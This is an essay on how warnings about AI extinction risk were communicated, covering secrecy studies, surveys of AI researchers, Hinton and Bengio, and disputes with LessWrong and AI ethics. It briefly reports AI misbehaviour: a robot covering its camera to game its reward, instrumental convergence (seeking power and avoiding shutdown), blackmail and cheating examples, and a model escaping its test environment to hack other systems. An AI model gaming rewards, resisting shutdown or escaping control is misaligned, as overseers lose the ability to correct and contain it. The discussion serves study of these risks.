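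### Experiments on secrecy and candour

The critics of GPT-2 trusted OpenAI less because it kept its model private, but secrecy can also impress people. Travers, Van Boven and Judd tested this in *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), using information about American foreign policy. People gave the information more weight in their decisions when they thought it had been secret rather than public. They also judged secret information to be of better quality and thought more highly of decisions that others had based on it.

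A company that says it has seen alarming results it cannot share might benefit from the same tendency. But these participants could read the supposedly secret information, whereas the public couldn't use GPT-2 or Mythos. People also expect governments to have spies and good reasons for secrecy. They may be less trusting of a company with something to sell, and machine-learning researchers may be even less trusting because they expect to check one another's results.

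In *Disclose your flaws!* (2016), Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme tested the effect of candour by having people read a blog post by a scientist whose study had a flaw. Readers rated the scientist's integrity and benevolence higher when he pointed out the flaw himself than when another scientist did. This is a good reason to admit a weakness that critics are likely to find. It gives less reason to admit a mistake nobody would ever notice, though there are other reasons to be honest.

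People who warn about AI also have to decide whether to admit how unsure they are. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read about subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw a single number, some saw it with a range, and others read only that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The range reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly, while the vague wording reduced it more.

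If the result carries over to AI, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 to 30 percent should lose little trust, and less than one who just says the risk is very uncertain. But statisticians calculate the range around an unemployment figure from data, while a range for the chance of extinction mostly reflects one person's judgment. A reader who mistakes that judgment for a measurement will trust it too much.

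### Quiet influence on policymakers

Campaigners also keep some things quiet for tactical reasons. For years, many people who worried about AI preferred to talk to researchers, executives and officials in private. They feared that public alarm would draw attention to how powerful AI might become and start a race to build it. They had some reason to fear this, since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the danger famous and, as Transformer notes, partly inspired the founding of OpenAI.

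The commentator Anton Leicht still opposes building a popular movement. He thinks AI safety's main strengths are its credibility with experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could ruin both. He also expects a broad movement to drop extinction in favour of whatever attracts supporters, such as opposition to data centres. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, experienced the problem of clumsy campaigning on a small scale when it hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down the AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race. Sherman said he regretted the language.

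Climate politics further supports Leicht's argument. American opinion on warming followed party leaders once they took sides in public, and a subject that officials handle quietly may avoid this partisan split for longer. But agreements made quietly can be fragile. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in 2023. His successor revoked it on his first day in office, and few voters would have known enough about it to object.

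Private influence also looks bad when somebody exposes it. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. The fellowship programme was not secret, but critics have since cited such links as proof of a hidden network. Richard Ngo, in a survey of 17 AI safety experts, said that outsiders struggle to know how far to trust the movement's stated motives, because sincere concern and deliberate pursuit of power often lead to the same behaviour. Several of the experts thought the field was too insular. A former Biden official said that people in Silicon Valley placed effective altruists just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil".

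Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI and that organised groups of voters will decide what the laws contain. If people who worry about extinction have no such group behind them, he expects legislators to leave out their concerns. The industry already has a political network, Leading the Future, which has reported raising more than $75 million.

It is harder to show that the AI safety movement lost public support by working in private. Most Americans already favoured regulation, and few had heard enough about the movement to distrust it. The harm was probably that few people would campaign or vote on the issue, although the distrust in Washington seems real.

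Keeping a dispute among colleagues can also leave it unresolved. Around 2006 the science fiction writer David Brin and others objected to plans to send radio messages to possible alien civilisations, which they feared might be hostile. Brin considered telling journalists but preferred a "collegiate approach", because publicity could damage the reputation of the whole search for extraterrestrial life. By his account, his colleagues largely ignored a request for a conference. Scientists met to discuss the subject in 2010 and 2015 but never agreed on rules, and people kept sending messages until at least 2017.

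## How AI researchers came to take the risk seriously

Eminent scientists warned politely that machines might escape human control long before anyone founded an organisation to prevent it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener did so in *Science* in 1960. Five years later I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, predicted that an "ultraintelligent" machine would design better machines than people could and leave human intelligence far behind. Hardly any AI researchers worked on the problem for the next 40 years. Wiener and Good had the standing and manners that advocates of restraint recommend, but computers were then so limited that the danger must have seemed remote.

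### Warnings from outside the universities

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI. He had no university degree and published mostly online, and his essays often treated AI researchers as if they had never thought hard about what would happen if they succeeded.

Most of those researchers ignored him. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics regarded people who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, compares the academics' suspicion to how you feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

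Some potential donors had doubts too. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. He complained that it had few impressive endorsements, and that its staff seemed to think they were unusually rational without having shown it. Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the institute at the time, later blamed nanotechnology's troubles partly on its advocates' scorn for chemists.

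A few experts had taken notice, however. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cited Yudkowsky's work in the 2009 edition of their textbook, the standard one in the field.

### A book, a conference and a technical paper

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom drew heavily on Yudkowsky's work and made much the same argument, but presented it differently. He laid out possibilities at length, avoided insulting AI researchers and warned in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended the book, but many AI researchers were unimpressed. In 2015 Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

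In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity, brought AI researchers together with people who feared superintelligence at a conference in Puerto Rico that was closed to journalists. An open letter from the meeting called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people signed it. Musk gave $10 million for grants. The letter did not mention extinction, and Yann LeCun, who has always dismissed that danger, signed it.

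*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave machine-learning researchers safety problems to work on. Its six authors included Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and John Schulman, and most of them were at Google or OpenAI. They described five ways an ordinary AI system could cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as their example. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover its own camera. A robot moving quickly might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid doing so. The six wrote that readers did not need to accept extreme scenarios to find such problems worth solving.

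David Baltimore had used the same tactic in 1974, when he left the vaguer worries about gene splicing out of the Berg letter because they would make the rest harder to accept. The drawback is that agreement with a modest request doesn't show what people think of the larger warning. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the number published each year had grown since 2016. But the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data, and researchers could do that work without believing that AI might kill anyone.

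### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, the research project led by Katja Grace, has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences about the danger four times since 2016. Its *FAQ* says the report on the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have changed little, so the answers can be compared over time.

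*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the main question about risk, researchers divide 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects of such machines on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table's last column gives the year by which such machines have a 50 percent chance of existing, according to the researchers' combined forecasts.

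| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Want AI safety prioritised more | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 47% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 69% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 70% | 2047 |

Two of the three measures changed, at different times. The expected date hardly changed until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after the second survey, and then moved 13 years earlier. Improved capabilities are the obvious explanation.

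Support for safety research rose earlier. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a separate 2019 survey in which 68 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety prioritised more. Nearly all of the increase therefore came within three years of *Concrete Problems*, before ChatGPT's release. This is some of the best evidence that a more respectable presentation helped. It is not conclusive, because AI also improved in those years, most famously when a Google DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The 2019 survey also described safety broadly, as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", which few engineers would oppose.

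The median chance that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change. By the third survey, in October 2023, they had seen GPT-4 and heard months of alarming public warnings. Yet the share who gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent the year before to 38 percent. The fall may only reflect a different mix of people, since the 2023 survey covered more conferences, but there is no sign of a rise.

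Small changes in a question's wording make a large difference to the answers. AI Impacts also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median was again 5 percent. When it asked another group about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10 percent. The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Scott Alexander's statement that over half of AI researchers hold this view relies on the top of that range.

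Some researchers object to the survey questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed out that only 15 percent of those invited responded, and that researchers who think the danger is silly may have ignored the invitation. The same problem probably affected the earlier surveys, so it casts more doubt on the reported level of concern than on the trend.

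An open-ended question gives a different impression. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries answered "What worries you most about AI?", and that an existential threat was not their main concern. This is compatible with taking the threat seriously, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

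Many researchers also seem not to know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 experts, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to seek power and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. They may be unconcerned because nobody has explained the argument to them, or they may never have looked into it because it sounded foolish.

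AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey, the latest in the series, with the words "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the dates researchers expect for advanced AI have evidently moved closer again. (AI Impacts calls it the largest at the time, but its own 2023 survey had over a thousand more respondents.) The researchers answered well before the Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026.

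### Hinton, Bengio and the 2023 statement

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun for their work on neural networks. In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger of AI. He had believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He was struck by how much the latest language models knew, and by how thousands of copies of a model can instantly share what each one learns, which people can't do.

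Bengio had known of the arguments for years without acting on them, but changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT appeared. He has since written about how hard it is for researchers to accept that work they are proud of might do great harm.

Both men therefore attributed the change mainly to what the machines could do. On 30 May they signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It named the worst outcome plainly but did not explain how it might happen, blame anyone or propose a law. This made it easy for rivals to sign together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all did. The statement fits Nate Soares's advice about content and Andrew Critch's advice about manners equally well.

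LeCun did not sign. Critch suspects that years of rudeness from safety advocates hardened LeCun's opinion, but a simpler explanation is that LeCun thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, so their progress gave him much less reason for alarm than it gave his co-winners.

By 2026 many more insiders were speaking up. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Schulman, who had helped write *Concrete Problems*. The signers warned of "a real risk" that AI will outrun people's ability to understand or control it, but did not use the word "extinction". Several said they signed because of the speed of progress, which had surprised one of them "again and again".

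Coxon, who resigned two months later, thought such moderation was misleading. In a message reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that senior researchers soften their words to the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Christiano was blunter than most and saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

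*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, attributes the change to advances in AI. AI researchers had promised too much in earlier decades and lost funding and respect during the "AI winters" that followed, so academics learned to value rigorous results and distrust predictions. They are still cautious, but so many capabilities now exist that a warning requires little speculation. On this account, academics disliked the early warnings because they were predictions, and would have distrusted them even if they had been more polite.

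### What machine-learning researchers like to read

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns tested which introductions to AI safety appealed to machine-learning researchers. They picked authors at random from three leading conferences, and 28 took part. Each rated several essays and talks from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative.

The readers most liked a series of blog posts by Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. A talk by Gates and an essay by Samuel Bowman, another machine-learning researcher, came next, followed by pieces by Schulman and Russell. The readers tended not to like essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which are popular among effective altruists. In their comments, the readers asked for empirical evidence and for pieces written by AI researchers, and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

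Gates and Burns concluded that the material the movement likes best may not work on the experts it wants to reach. Their readers raised several objections:

- Liking an essay is different from being persuaded by it. Steinhardt's series hardly discusses AI risk before its last post, so a researcher could enjoy it and carry on exactly as before. One reader remarked that an article on some other subject could have won.
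- The essays differed in author, content and tone all at once. Researchers may call an argument "speculative" when a stranger makes it and "deep" when a famous colleague does. To find out, Gates and Burns would have had to swap the names on the essays.
- Gates helped run the survey and also gave one of the talks, so participants may have been kind to it. Gates replied that they had been quite willing to criticise.

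Gates's talk dealt directly with alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and existential risk. Although Gates was not an AI researcher, the talk did as well as Bowman's essay and better than Schulman's, so the audience did not reject every outsider who mentioned catastrophe. Gates described interviews with researchers like those in the audience and took their objections seriously, which may have mattered more than who was speaking. With 28 participants, though, the exact order could easily have come out differently.

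### Academics and LessWrong

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who studies AI safety at MIT, took the risk seriously early on but still felt unwelcome among the people who had raised it. Over five days on Twitter, he criticised LessWrong, the online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, saying it seemed designed to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. His first example was an economist who had posted a theoretical paper on alignment there. Commenters attacked the paper's assumptions instead of asking what followed from them, and as far as Hadfield-Menell knew, the economist never worked on the subject again.

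His second example was a model he, Russell and others had published in 2016, in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn what they are. He meant it as a precise language for describing alignment problems. He said people from LessWrong took it for a proposed solution, argued that it would fail and never tried to understand what it was for.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that the site had more than 100 posts about the model and that he had spent over 50 hours on it. He thought the model had received too much attention, not too little. He blamed Russell for presenting it in public as a solution, and pointed out that Hadfield-Menell had never explained his view on the site. Hadfield-Menell replied that he had explained it to many LessWrong users in person and found doing so exhausting.

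Lawrence Chan, who knew both groups, thought each side was partly right. He said that the misunderstanding was widespread and that MIRI deserved some blame for treating the work uncharitably, but that Russell's colleagues had not tried very hard to communicate. The dispute shows that a community can give someone's work a lot of attention and still drive them away.

The harm this did is harder to assess. Hadfield-Menell kept his distance from LessWrong but went on working on alignment, so bad treatment did not change his mind about the problem. The economist apparently gave up, but Hadfield-Menell would not identify him, and Habryka suspected that the story was misleading.

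Other critics think the main fault is insularity. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere. The delay is a reasonable excuse, but researchers who avoid peer review also avoid the outsiders most likely to find their mistakes. One group of researchers has compared studies of "scheming" AI with the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which scientists saw what they hoped to see.

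Members of the movement agree with some of this. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 safety experts what mistakes their community had made. Common answers included being insular, relying too much on theory, and putting people off with weird or extreme views. Several of the experts criticised MIRI, but no one from MIRI was available for an interview.

### Unfalsifiable stories

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), they attack the blunt version of the argument, complaining that Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on parables. The chapter on why AI would have alien goals contains a dialogue between two extraterrestrials and a long story about an imaginary company, but almost no research on real models.

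Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training resembles evolution, which shaped people to spread their genes but produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could act only on genes, whereas AI developers adjust every connection in a network directly. They think a better comparison is a child's upbringing, which is fairly predictable. They also say that the examples of bad behaviour in the online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, such as blackmail and cheating, look human rather than alien. They expect AI to pass through a long stage in which it can cause trouble but not take over, so that people can correct mistakes as they did with cars and planes.

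Their harshest charge is that the book's method is closer to theology than to science, because no observation could count against it. They add that they do not want to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares merely by calling them religious leaders. Saphra used a similar comparison, and Hadfield-Menell wrote of "pseudo-religious beliefs". The comparison is boundary work, but it also contains a specific complaint that the other side can answer by saying what evidence would change its mind.

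The first replies, on a forum for effective altruists, mostly defended the use of theory. One commenter wrote that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so demanding examples beforehand means ignoring a valid argument. Another thought the dispute about alien goals didn't matter, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous too. The second reply is better because it doesn't depend on the claim for which the book had the least evidence.

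Events have since weakened one part of the essay. Barnett and colleagues' case for learning from mistakes assumes that the mistakes will be small at first, and the Hugging Face incident fits that assumption, since people survived it and could study it. But they also wrote that the most plausible risks are those with precedents in existing systems, and there is now a precedent for a model escaping its test environment and hacking other systems.

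### The divide with AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, are also adjacent experts, and many have rejected the warning about extinction. When thousands of people signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded within days that the letter distracted people from harm that companies were already doing.

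*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four ways in which AI safety and AI ethics researchers deal with each other. They can try to discredit each other, refuse to engage, share conferences while talking past each other, or look for shared problems without hiding their disagreements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the last. They say confrontation can expose hidden assumptions but often turns into personal attacks, as when ethicists attribute bad intentions to the founders of AI safety, or safety researchers dismiss ethics as "non-technical". They expect such quarrels to put off newcomers and people with mixed opinions.

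To find common ground between AI ethics and AI safety, researchers compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harm, while the safety papers dealt more with preventing future harm from more capable systems. Both addressed transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

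The comparison shows that the two groups could work together on some problems, but it does not show that hostility keeps them apart. Titles and abstracts contain few insults, and the study left out blog posts, where much of the quarrelling happens. The groups also compete for money and public attention, and would do so even if everyone were polite.

### The three views and the record on AI

Comparing Bostrom with Yudkowsky comes close to testing whether conduct is secondary. They made similar arguments within a few years of each other, and money and signatures followed Bostrom's politer version. But Bostrom also had an Oxford post, and neural networks had started to beat other methods of recognising images in 2012. The early rise in support for safety research is better evidence that restraint helped. However, that support was for making AI reliable, and the surveys give no sign that the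 restrained approach made researchers think extinction more likely.

Advances in AI capabilities explain the changes after 2022 better than researchers' conduct does. Those changes include the shift to earlier forecasts and Hinton and Bengio coming to take the risk seriously. The limited capabilities of early machines also help explain why Wiener and Good had so little effect. But capabilities don't explain everything, because LeCun saw the same advances and was not persuaded.

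The strongest argument for the alarm view is that blunt early warnings recruited the people who later made the argument respectably. Transformer reports that many prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field. At least three of the people who wrote *Concrete Problems* had dealt with MIRI beforehand. Christiano had written a paper with Yudkowsky, and Amodei and Steinhardt had both attended a long discussion of AI risk with MIRI's staff in October 2013. If the early essays had been as cautious as academics wanted, these people might have worked on something else.

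We know much more about the people the essays attracted than about those they repelled, because the second group left no papers on AI safety to count. Russell might have taken up the problem without prompting, since he had already asked, in the 1995 first edition of his textbook, what would happen if AI succeeded. Some readers accepted only half of the message. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in building general AI, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

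Advocates of restraint said their view would be undermined if experts accepted a warning from people who had spent years insulting them. That has not quite happened. Most AI researchers who now take the danger seriously seem to have been convinced by what AI systems can do or by colleagues they respected, rather than directly by Yudkowsky. Blunt writers may have been good at finding a few unusual recruits but bad at persuading a profession, in which case the two styles served different purposes.

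It is less clear how deeply the profession has accepted the warning. Most signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* presumably still work at the companies they want governments to be able to slow down. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, written by an academic, notes that some of the writer's colleagues say AI will surely surpass people at every mental task soon enough, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".
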